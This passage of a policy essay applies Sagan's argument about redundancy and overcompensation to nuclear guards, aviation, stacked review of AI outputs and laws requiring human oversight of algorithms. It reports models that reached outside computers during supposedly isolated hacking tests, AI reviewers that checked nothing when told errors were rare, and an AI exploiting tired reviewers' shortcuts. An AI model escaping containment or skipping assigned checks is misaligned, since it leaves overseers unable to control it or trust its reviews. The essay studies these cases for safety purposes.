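Of these writers, only Navid Ghaffarzadegan formally tried to separate the effect of overcompensation from that of Sagan's other two mechanisms. He simulated a guard force using system dynamics, a method for tracking quantities that affect each other over time. He presented the model at a conference in 2007 and published a version in *Risk Analysis* in 2008.

The simulation starts with two risky facilities that need five guards each. There are only eight guards, 80 per cent of the number needed, and Ghaffarzadegan uses this ratio as his measure of security. Managers learn of changes in security after six months on average. When they think security is below the target of 100 per cent, they hire more guards, which takes about three months. If nothing else happens, security rises to the target and stays there.

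He then added each mechanism as a further loop, using insiders to represent common-mode failure. The managers can properly supervise only ten guards, and beyond that number terrorists can more easily place their own people in the force. These infiltrators make the terrorists stronger, so the site needs more guards, which makes infiltration easier still. In this run, security rose at first but fell before it reached the target. Shirking made the force inefficient and worsened the damage from infiltration.

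In the overcompensation loop, managers add facilities at a rate of 15 per cent a year when perceived security is exactly on target. They add them faster if security seems better than the target, and stop if it seems 15 per cent below the target. They never close a facility, but they use each one less when they feel unsafe. If they think security has fallen to half the target, they cut use from 90 to 50 per cent of capacity, which reduces the guards each facility needs from 5.25 to 3.75.

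With overcompensation alone, security in the simulation moved up and down around an acceptable level while the numbers of guards and facilities both grew. When the simulation combined overcompensation with infiltration, security fell less than it had with infiltration alone, because the managers noticed the trouble and cut back. In this simulation, the managers' willingness to adjust activity led them to expand but also protected them.

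The result was worse when Ghaffarzadegan repeated the simulation over longer periods, up to six years, with terrorists of four different strengths. When the terrorists were weak, the managers felt safe, so they built more facilities and hired more guards until they had more guards than they could supervise. Infiltration could then send the system into decline. Weaker terrorists delayed this but did not prevent it. In the abstract of the 2008 article, Ghaffarzadegan concludes that overcompensation does not itself backfire, but brings the system to a critical state in which common-mode failure can easily affect it.

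Bunn's complaint about assumed curves also applies to Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, which assumes, for example, that the chance of infiltration rises twentyfold when the force grows from ten guards to twelve. Ghaffarzadegan chose simulation because real data on security are hard to get, and his results are best read as consequences of plausible assumptions.

His measure of security also doesn't account for the risk added by having more facilities. It compares the strength of the guards with the strength that the facilities need, so a country with four well-guarded facilities scores the same as one with two. If even a well-guarded facility has some chance of being successfully attacked, doubling the number of facilities about doubles the expected number of successful attacks. At 15 per cent growth a year, the number of facilities doubles in less than five years. The finding that overcompensation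 causes no backfire therefore means only that each facility can remain as well protected as before, and the total danger can still grow.

### When there is no warning

The reassuring part of Ghaffarzadegan's result also depends on managers being able to see how secure they are, even if six months late. Real managers of nuclear sites can't see this, because terrorist attacks on these sites are so rare that a weak guard force and a strong one would usually have the same record.

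In the simulation's equations, overcompensation alone can make each facility less secure. Suppose there are ten guards and two facilities, and the managers believe that security is on target whatever happens. They therefore hire no more guards, but keep adding facilities at 15 per cent a year. At normal levels of use, the guards start with about 95 per cent of the strength they need and have about 45 per cent after five years, even though nobody has infiltrated the force or shirked.

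This case is extreme because the equations give managers who feel perfectly safe no reason to hire guards for a new facility, whereas real managers would presumably hire some. But it shows that the harmless version of overcompensation depends on a signal that makes managers stop. Where disasters are too rare to provide that signal, mock attacks could provide it instead. They would then help limit overcompensation even though they can't measure it, but they would need to be frequent. At the simulation's rate of growth, managers tested every three years could increase their number of facilities by more than half between tests.

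### The high reliability school's answer

The high reliability researchers did much of their fieldwork before Sagan named overcompensation, but their work contains an answer to his argument. Downer notes that in 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts identified redundancy as a key strategy of successful organisations, and that they were critical of managers who wanted to remove it for efficiency. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them.

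La Porte and Paula Consolini describe the people who work in such places as "fear[ing] being lulled into supposing they have prepared for every contingency". Overcompensation requires people to trust their backups and to want more output badly enough to act on that trust. It would rarely happen in an organisation whose members stay worried and whose leaders put safety first. On this view, Sagan has described how badly run organisations misuse redundancy.

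The passage comes from *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), in which Dulac, Marais and Leveson develop earlier objections by Leveson and her colleagues. They argue that the organisations in these studies faced unusually little conflict between safety and output. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the Navy could delay or cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In wartime the same crews would have to balance safety against speed. Air traffic control exists mainly to keep aircraft apart, so it too can put safety first more easily than a company that has to sell something.

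NASA's shuttle programme had much less freedom. Dulac and colleagues report that it operated with more than 3,000 waivers for a little over 4,000 critical components. These waivers allowed flights to go ahead despite unresolved problems. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of Node 2, a module that would effectively complete the International Space Station. During this time, NASA's managers kept saying that safety came first.

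The carriers and control centres also used stable technology. La Porte and Consolini themselves described technical processes that had changed little and that staff understood almost completely. But overcompensation begins when an organisation does something more dangerous than before. The good record of these organisations shows that people can work with many backups for a long time without becoming reckless, at least while the work stays the same. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if a new safeguard made a more ambitious operation seem possible.

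### Aviation

Aviation is a better place to look for that evidence, because airlines have relied on redundancy for decades while expanding what they do. Downer accepts that overcompensation can happen, but thinks it is even harder to quantify than shirking. He also says that designers may see less need to test a part rigorously or build in extra strength if it has a backup. This weakens the safeguard without changing the activity, so it is closer to shirking than to overcompensation.

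His clearest example of possible overcompensation is the June 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show in Habsheim, France. One commentator claimed that the pilot had grown so used to the computer keeping the aircraft safe that he flew too slowly to clear a line of trees. The pilot denied this and blamed a faulty altimeter. As with *Challenger*, the case depends on what somebody was thinking, and the pilot, who was best placed to know, had a reason to prefer another explanation.

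A safety rule that Downer mentions in passing may be more instructive. Airlines once needed three or four engines to cross wide oceans, and regulators later let them use aircraft with two. This has the structure of overcompensation, since more trustworthy engines led to a riskier use of them. But the regulators attached conditions. One is that the same people can't do the same maintenance job on both engines. The permission depends on the engines failing independently, and this rule protects that independence. Downer describes a three-engined Lockheed airliner on which the same staff had checked all three engines and, on each one, left out the rings that stop oil from leaking.

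Redundancy has not made flying more dangerous overall. Downer writes that aircraft in service generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict. He argues that this is because regulators in practice rely on the record of earlier aircraft and require new designs to closely resemble them. He doesn't credit the calculations, which depend on a degree of independence that nobody can measure. Aviation therefore has both things that the nuclear site with no warning lacked. There are enough flights to show how often parts fail, and regulators limit how far the industry can move from what it already knows. Downer warns that newer technologies without such a record must rely much more directly on the calculations.

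### Remedies

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan mainly cautions against adding more people simply because it is the most tempting response to a threat. Downer repeats this advice as "think twice about redundancy". Sagan's advice about new nuclear states was more specific. In *More Will Be Worse*, his side of the debate with Waltz, he listed programmes for checking the reliability of personnel among the kinds of help the United States might offer.

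Most of Sagan's critics wanted to make the safeguards work better. Ghaffarzadegan recommended that managers increase their ability to supervise guards as the force grows. When he added this policy to a simulation with all three of Sagan's mechanisms, infiltration no longer reduced security. Bunn wanted regulators to set the size of guard forces using test results and knowledge of how people behave in groups. He also wanted dangerous sites to be able to defeat attackers as capable as those in recent terrorist attacks. Apostolakis favoured a risk-informed approach, which generally means estimating how likely and how harmful different attacks would be and spending money where it reduces the danger most.

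Others thought the organisation mattered more than the number of guards. Westrum (2004), in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, proposed assessing each plant's culture and supporting the plants that had what he called a generative culture. He doubted that extra guards would help the others much. Carroll and Rudolph (2006), in *Design of high reliability organizations in health care*, set out principles for hospitals, combining formal controls with informal practices that include open inquiry into problems.

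These measures would make a safeguard less likely to work worse than people expect, and a more effective safeguard allows more extra activity before the added risk cancels its benefit. But the measures don't stop managers from expanding that activity. A plant with well-supervised guards and an open culture could still take on so much dangerous work that it ended up less safe, although staff who can speak openly are more likely to point this out.

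Dulac and colleagues prefer removing hazards to adding protection against them. A designer can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape two connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. If a hazard is gone, greater activity can't bring it back. Many of their other suggestions only reduce a hazard, and people can offset that reduction by taking more risk, just as they can with other safeguards. Dulac and colleagues praise air traffic control for keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake in time, but an authority that trusted its new radar could let aircraft fly closer together.

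The measures that address overcompensation most directly restrict what people may do with the added safety. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing, but Dulac and colleagues point out that such a sailor can't order one to go ahead. The rule for two-engined airliners allows the riskier flight but requires the airline to keep the engines' maintenance separate. Similarly, if a plant added guards and wanted to store a larger amount of dangerous material as a result, a regulator could refuse until the larger force had defeated a mock attack on the larger store.

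## What does the argument predict when several people review AI outputs?

Organisations that use AI to write code, letters or medical reports often have someone check each output before anyone uses it. If one check seems too few, they can use stacked review, in which two or more people check the same output, in sequence or in parallel. This is the kind of redundancy Sagan wrote about, with reviewers in place of guards.

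Sagan didn't write about AI review, so this extends his argument beyond his own cases. If he is right about organisations in general, managers who add a reviewer will believe that fewer errors get through, and some will then use the AI in riskier ways. They might send more output through review, give the AI harder or more consequential tasks, drop earlier tests, accept a weaker model, or release their product sooner.

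Others have applied related ideas to AI. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) comes closest. It argues that easy ways to undo the mistakes of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may weaken efforts to avoid those mistakes. The paper treats this as moral hazard as well as risk compensation, because the developer who gains speed from a shortcut isn't the one who has to make the constant repairs. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies the ideas of Wilde and Peltzman to safety measures for language models, though it is about how the models behave rather than how managers do.

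The blog post *The N-Tier Confirmation Cascade* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that adding tiers of human approval can make AI less safe, because the tiers create more items to review and tire the reviewers. In its account, an AI that learns from tired reviewers' feedback then learns to exploit their shortcuts. This differs from overcompensation because the checks themselves get worse.

### Overcompensation and slack reviewing

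Suppose 1,000 AI outputs contain 20 errors. One reviewer catches 80 per cent of them and misses 4. A second reviewer checks the same outputs and catches half of those 4, leaving 2.

The managers now feel safe enough to triple the output and give the AI harder tasks, on which it makes mistakes twice as often. The reviewers face 3,000 outputs with 120 errors. Together they still catch 90 per cent, but the managers have overcompensated, because 12 errors escape, three times as many as with one reviewer.

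In social shirking, the output and the tasks stay the same, but each reviewer relies on the other and checks less carefully, until each catches only 50 per cent of the errors that reach them. Ten of the 20 errors get past the first reviewer and 5 get past both, which is also more than one careful reviewer would miss.

| | Outputs | Errors | Share caught | Errors that escape | Escapes per 1,000 outputs |
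|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Two careful reviewers | 1,000 | 20 | 90% | 2 | 2 |
| Two careful reviewers, more and harder work | 3,000 | 120 | 90% | 12 | 4 |
| Two slack reviewers, same work | 1,000 | 20 | 75% | 5 | 5 |

An organisation that tracked the share of errors caught would notice the shirking but miss the overcompensation, because overcompensation leaves that share at 90 per cent. If it tracked escaped errors per 1,000 outputs, it would find 4, the same as before it added the second reviewer, and might decide that nothing had got worse. It would see the increase only if it counted all the errors that escaped.

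By the break-even condition, the benefit of a reviewer who halves the number of errors that escape is gone once the number of incoming errors doubles. Here it grew sixfold. The example also favours the managers, because it assumes that reviewers still catch the same share of errors with three times the work and harder material. If the extra load cut each reviewer's catch rate to 50 per cent, 30 errors would escape.

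NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, may be a real case of shirking. Someone had apparently installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman quotes a scientist who said the mistake "somehow got through despite the normal reviews and the additional reviews". Norman suspects that it got through partly because so many people were checking. But he gives no evidence of what the reviewers were thinking, and careful reviewers could all have missed the mistake if they worked from the same drawings. Nothing in his account suggests that NASA flew a riskier mission because it had so many reviewers, so Genesis isn't an example of overcompensation.

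People reviewing AI outputs may shirk too. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate human overseers as AI becomes more reliable. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that radiologists using AI in a breast cancer screening programme spent less time on examinations that it had tagged as normal. The paper presents this as a better use of the radiologists' time, and it may be, if the tags are reliable.

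In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers had a language model check AI drafts and told it how common errors were. When told the error rate was 2 per cent, three in four of the AI reviewers checked nothing. At 5 per cent, where a full check took about as much time as an unchecked error would waste on average, 54 per cent checked every line. In the example above, a careful first review reduces the share of outputs with an error from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, so a second reviewer who reasoned like the model would have even less reason to check them. According to the paper, the test provides no direct evidence about people.

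### More output

Output is the easiest thing for managers to increase, because an AI can produce more at little extra expense. If they had limited output for fear of errors, a second reviewer gives them a reason to lift the limit. But a second person's review also takes time, so output can't grow much unless the organisation hires more reviewers or each one works faster. AI reviewers don't have this constraint, and the best field evidence comes from organisations that added them to human reviewers.

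Much of the evidence comes from software, where a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and others review it before it is merged into the project. In February 2025 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI that comments on pull requests. A human maintainer still decides whether to merge each one, so the AI's review is added to the human one. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers who began to use Copilot Reviewer with others who had not yet done so, across 3,937 projects.

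After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests. The overcompensation argument predicts an increase, but this one is small. It would cancel the new layer's benefit only if the AI stopped less than about 9 per cent of the errors that would otherwise have escaped. Xu and colleagues did not count escaped errors, so we cannot tell from their data whether the increase cancelled the benefit.

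The timing fits the argument less well. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, returned to their old level and then fell below those of the comparison group. Pull requests kept rising from bots, which are mostly simple programs that do routine jobs by fixed rules. Xu and colleagues had expected fast, predictable feedback to make contributing easier. They also expected people to shift work to bots, partly because language models tend to favour machine-generated text. Neither explanation depends on people believing that the code had become safer.

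Maintainers also chose when to start using the AI reviewer, and some may have started because they were already overwhelmed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with 2,590 respondents, supports this reading. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of pull requests, and interviews suggested that rising volume leads people to adopt AI review. Overcompensation would require the extra review to come before the extra volume.

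*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger increase at one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

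Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent of pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

Despite this, the usual measures of quality barely changed. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that these measures miss many defects and incidents. The number of bad changes can also rise while the rate stays flat, if volume is growing. They estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while total pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold.

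The company added a layer of AI review and doubled its output, but overcompensation is not the only possible explanation. The order to double output came before AI reviewers covered most of the code, and it gave everyone a reason to produce more whether or not they trusted the review. The AI tools also made code quicker to write. Throughput changed by only about 10 per cent at the date of the order, and most of the gain followed each developer's own use of the tools. The AI reviewers also partly replaced human ones, so the company was not simply stacking reviewers.

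The figures could still reflect some overcompensation. Managers may have let volume keep growing because the AI reviewers seemed to keep up, and late in the study the company began to replace human review of some changes with AI review and automatic approval. To show that trust in review caused the growth, one would need a counterpart to the 1958 briefing on sealed-pit weapons, such as a record of a manager citing the AI reviewers as a reason to allow more changes. It would also help to study a similar company that added AI reviewers without an output target.

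### Harder or more consequential tasks

A manager who has kept AI away from code that handles payments might allow it once two people check every change. This could lead to more errors and make each one more harmful. The reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) cites research on professional developers who, on unfamiliar tasks, let AI agents lead the work and watched what the program did instead of reading the code line by line.

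The field studies give mixed evidence on whether tasks get harder. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Developers were therefore taking on more substantial work as well as more of it. But adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. If mistakes are most serious in the company's long-established code, output grew mainly where they are less serious.

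Xu and colleagues found that after maintainers on GitHub adopted the AI reviewer, pull requests from human accounts added about 14 per cent fewer lines and touched about 34 per cent fewer files, while those from bots added about 4 per cent more lines. Contributors may have divided their work into smaller pieces to suit the AI reviewer, which is the opposite of what this prediction implies.

Size is a poor measure of difficulty, because a one-line change to a payment system can do more harm than a thousand lines of documentation. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), some studies find that AI-written pull requests are larger than others and some find that they are smaller, even among studies that draw on the same dataset.

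The theoretical case is stronger. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares AI to a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher, so she falls further. If an AI system keeps becoming more powerful and will fail at some point, a safety measure that postpones the first failure also makes that failure worse. Reviewers could have this effect if they catch the small errors on easy tasks, because managers would see a good record and move the AI to work where the first serious error would be a disaster.

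This argument requires a stronger assumption than Sagan's. It assumes that a failure will come sooner or later whatever anyone does, but an organisation can keep its AI on easy tasks indefinitely. It doesn't require anyone to overrate the safeguard, though, and would still hold if the climber knew exactly how much her chalk helps.

### Fewer tests and weaker models

Review usually comes last, so managers who trust it may see the earlier precautions as unnecessary. Suppose the managers in the example switch to a cheaper model that makes twice as many mistakes. The 1,000 outputs now contain 40 errors, and two careful reviewers miss 4, as many as one reviewer missed with the better model. The switch has cancelled the benefit of the second reviewer. Dropping an automated test that used to remove half the errors before review would have the same effect.

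Published arguments for redundancy could encourage this. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues, contrary to Sagan, that even a modestly accurate AI can make people much safer if the two tend to miss different hazards. In its example, a person who catches 80 per cent of hazards works alongside an AI that catches 60 per cent. Together they miss only 8 per cent of hazards, compared with 20 per cent for the person alone.

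The calculation assumes independent errors and a fixed workload, and the benefit would vanish if the pair faced 2.5 times as many hazards. The paper also pairs a tired person on a night shift, who catches only 50 per cent of hazards, with an AI that catches 70 per cent. Together they miss 15 per cent, which is still fewer than a rested person working alone would miss. The paper presents this as a reason to add the AI, but a manager could just as easily use it to justify longer night shifts.

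There is some evidence that people who use AI skip checks, but little that they do so because someone added a reviewer. *The Kitchen Loop* cites 2025 research in which 36 per cent of practitioners who generated code with AI skipped quality assurance entirely. Another 10 per cent asked the AI that had written the code to check it, which risks common-mode failure. Both groups may have been in a hurry rather than relying on another reviewer to catch errors.

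Breast cancer screening is a clearer case of one check replacing another. Screening programmes often have two radiologists read each scan and settle disagreements with a further reading, called arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used past cases to estimate the effect of replacing one of the two readers with an AI. Human readings before arbitration would fall by 46.4 per cent, arbitration readings would rise by 60.3 per cent, and the readers would need about a third less time overall.

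The estimated number of cancers found rose by 17.7 or 20.2 per cent, depending on how a site arbitrated. The new arrangement missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found, 35 of which the researchers considered high risk. But the gains and losses had been measured, and the arrangement found more cancers overall. Dropping a check is a mistake when managers assume, without measuring, that the new one makes up for it.

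*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a related problem in which one company builds a general-purpose AI, specialists adapt it for particular uses, and a regulator sets minimum safety standards. Under the paper's assumptions, weak regulation can backfire, but suitable standards for both the builder and the specialists make the AI safer and improve its performance compared with no regulation. A builder who leaves safety to the specialists would be shirking rather than overcompensating. But the same solution could work inside an organisation, where a minimum standard for the AI model itself would stop managers from accepting a worse model because reviewers will check its outputs.

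### The laboratory tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Both companies had meant to isolate the tests from the internet, and both ran the models with fewer safeguards than their released products have. If they left off those safeguards because they trusted the isolation, the incidents would resemble overcompensation, except that the safeguard they relied on was isolation rather than additional reviewers.

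The companies give a different reason. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company tests without its usual safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also cites the need to understand the models' capabilities. A safeguard that blocks hacking would prevent such a test from measuring how well a model can hack.

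Still, it seems the companies would not have run the tests this way if they had not trusted the isolation. Anthropic writes that leaving off the safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs that models might have reached the internet. The airborne alert was much the same. The Air Force wanted it for fear of a surprise attack, but defended it to Eisenhower by arguing that the new bombs were safe to fly. The missing safeguards also mattered. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI (2026) concluded in its technical report that its own would have detected it.

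A change over time is missing. A laboratory that used to test with its safeguards on, then improved its isolation and switched the safeguards off, would fit Sagan's argument well. If the laboratory instead planned from the start to test without safeguards and rely on isolation, it made one risky decision, possibly a reasonable one, but it did not take more risk because a safeguard was added.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. They may have trusted the isolation to hold. But OpenAI says that people did not yet understand what the agents' activity meant for containment, so the staff may have let the test continue without any special trust in the other safeguards.

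### Earlier release

Managers who expect reviewers to catch the remaining errors may cut a trial short and release a product sooner. But review takes time, so adding another layer of it could also delay the release.

Code changes often take longer to get through review when AI has written or reviewed them. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company that introduced an AI review bot. Developers accepted 73.8 per cent of the bot's comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours and 52 minutes to 8 hours and 20 minutes. In the study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. Xu and colleagues found that people's own pull requests merged at a rate about 4 per cent higher if AI had reviewed them, while bots' pull requests merged at a rate about 21 per cent lower.

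These figures are evidence against the idea that extra review speeds up each piece of work. They are only weak evidence about release dates, because a company can spend longer on every change and still launch its product a month early. A proper test of the prediction would compare the planned and actual dates of similar releases, some with an added reviewer and some without.

Human review can also be part of the case for deploying an AI. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, on whether its models could scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that this argument assumed strong human oversight without demonstrating it. A developer that deployed a model earlier because of such an assumption would be overcompensating.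 However, the objection is about the quality of the argument and doesn't show that any deployment happened earlier.

### What to fix before adding a reviewer

Managers can limit overcompensation by deciding, before they add a safeguard, what they will do with the extra safety. Before the second reviewer starts, they can write down how many outputs the AI may produce each week, which tasks it may do, which tests each output must pass first and what would justify a release. Any later increase is then a separate decision that needs its own evidence. He et al. similarly think software companies should set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer.

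Such a limit can still allow some growth. In the example, the second reviewer cuts escaped errors from 4 to 2. If the managers want to keep at least half of that gain, they can accept up to 3 escaped errors, which allows 30 incoming errors instead of 20. They could produce 50 per cent more of the same work or accept an error rate of 3 per cent instead of 2, but not both.

This calculation works only if managers know how much the second reviewer catches of what the first misses. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors when working alone, managers who multiplied the two rates would think that incoming errors could grow fivefold before the benefit of the second reviewer was gone. But if the second reviewer catches only half of what the first misses, the limit is a doubling. Managers should therefore credit each layer only with the share it catches of the errors that earlier layers missed,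 and give it no credit until someone has measured that share.

Ordinary work provides too few errors to measure the second reviewer's catch rate quickly. Only 4 of the 20 errors reach the second reviewer, and someone who catches half of errors on average has a 31 per cent chance of catching at least 3 of the 4. Planting known errors is faster. *Counting the Bandages* did this with AI reviewers, which caught about a third of the planted errors when they looked up one item and all of them when they looked up nine. If an organisation planted 100 errors and the first reviewer missed 20, a second reviewer who catches half on average would have less than a 1 per cent chance of catching 16 or more of those 20, so a catch rate of 80 per cent would be unlikely to be luck.

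Planted errors can be used to test reviewers without warning, an advantage over mock attacks on nuclear sites, where the guards know they are being tested. The organisation can mix the errors into ordinary work, as long as somebody removes them before anyone uses the output. The errors need to resemble real mistakes, including the kinds that both reviewers tend to miss. If the AI moves to harder tasks, the organisation has to measure again with errors from those tasks.

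It also helps to know whether the second reviewer is relying on the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a study in which four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after seeing a first reader's marks. For half the cases, the researchers hid whether those marks came from a person or an AI. A company could similarly hide the first review altogether in some cases and compare what the second reviewer finds with and without it. This would detect shirking, but to detect overcompensation the company has to watch the managers.

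*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends monitoring how often reviewers escalate a problem, how good their decisions to override the AI are, whether they report near misses and whether they could have changed the outcome. The last of these matters even where the law requires a reviewer. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which is about academic publishing, adds that people should judge a safeguard partly by how behaviour changes once it is in place. For stacked review, that means recording volume, task difficulty, earlier tests and release dates for some time before and after the new reviewer starts.

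The number of errors that the second reviewer catches can serve as an early warning. In the example, it rises from 2 to 12 after the managers expand. The second reviewer catches only half of the errors that reach them, so another 12 get through, but the managers could take the higher number as proof that the second review is worth paying for.

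## Does requiring a human reviewer lead to riskier uses of AI being permitted?

When a manager adds a reviewer and then expands the use of AI, the same organisation trusts the check and takes the risk. But often a legislator, court or military command has to give permission first. Because a person will check the AI system's output, they may allow a system they would otherwise have refused. This would also be overcompensation, but by people who may never see the reviewer at work.

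Permitting a riskier use of AI is a mistake only if the permission depends on the reviewer and the reviewer does worse than expected. Suppose clerks in a benefits office wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 claims. An algorithm would wrongly refuse 80, so legislators would not accept it alone. They allow it with a human reviewer, whom they expect to correct half of its wrong refusals, leaving 40. But the reviewer corrects only 8 and wrongly refuses 6 claims that the algorithm had granted. That leaves 78 wrong refusals, so claimants are worse off than they were with the clerks. To match the clerks, the reviewer would have had to cut wrong refusals by a quarter, from 80 to 60.

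If the algorithm had wrongly refused only 50 claims, legislators could have allowed it without a reviewer. Requiring one would then have regulated how the algorithm was used without expanding the uses of AI that the law allowed.

### Green's argument

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that governments make this mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials be free to override the algorithm or that human involvement be "meaningful". All of them are based on the assumption that people are able to carry out this oversight.

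Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms in the way that policies requiring human review expect. He argues that these policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because having a person involved seems to answer the objections to an algorithm without fixing its faults. The policies can also let agencies and vendors escape blame when an algorithm does harm. Green says they provide "a false sense of security", which is close to Sagan's phrase about people who run nuclear systems.

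The evidence for the first step is mostly experimental. People show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, but they also overrule good advice. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people recruited online used a risk algorithm's advice to make predictions about criminal defendants. They did worse than the algorithm alone and could not judge its accuracy. The advice also led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones. The participants were not judges, who have training and more information. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU's draft AI Act, cites a later online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

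People do better in some settings. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the staff's software display some wrong risk scores. The paper reports that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They also knew what the caller had alleged, so they had some basis for doubting a score.

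A later meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), helps to explain the difference. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But the combination tended to do better than the people alone when they were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

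This makes Green's first claim look too general. A human check is most likely to improve a flawed algorithm that is worse than the official using it. When the algorithm is better, the check may add errors, but the algorithm's accuracy could then justify its use. The danger arises when legislators don't know which is better and assume that the combination must be better than either.

### Did a court allow an algorithm because judges would check it?

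Green's second step is a causal claim, which is harder to support because governments might have adopted the same algorithms without an oversight rule. His example of *State v. Loomis* is useful because the court gave its reasons.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing, among other things, a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Its maker kept the method secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence, because it said a decisive score would raise constitutional problems. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and expected judges to use their discretion in each case.

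In Loomis's case, the court said that its permission to use COMPAS depended on trust in the judges reviewing the score. This is the closest legal parallel to the Air Force colonels who told Eisenhower that sealed-pit bombs were safe enough to fly. It differs from Sagan's mechanism because judges had discretion long before COMPAS existed, so the court was relying on an existing safeguard to justify a new risk, and the warnings were the only safeguard it added. The case also does not show that anyone was worse off, because the trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score.

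Critics of weak oversight disagree about the remedy. The British government once proposed removing the data protection rule that restricts fully automated decisions. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* accepted that officials may rubber-stamp a computer's rating, but argued that this was a reason to keep the rule and demand genuine oversight. If people give up on human review because it often fails, governments may fully automate decisions instead of dropping the algorithm.

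Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than assume it does. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead. Walter similarly wants regulators to use human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Under either proposal, having an untested reviewer would no longer be a reason to permit a use of AI.

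### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The rule that Britain proposed to remove came from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

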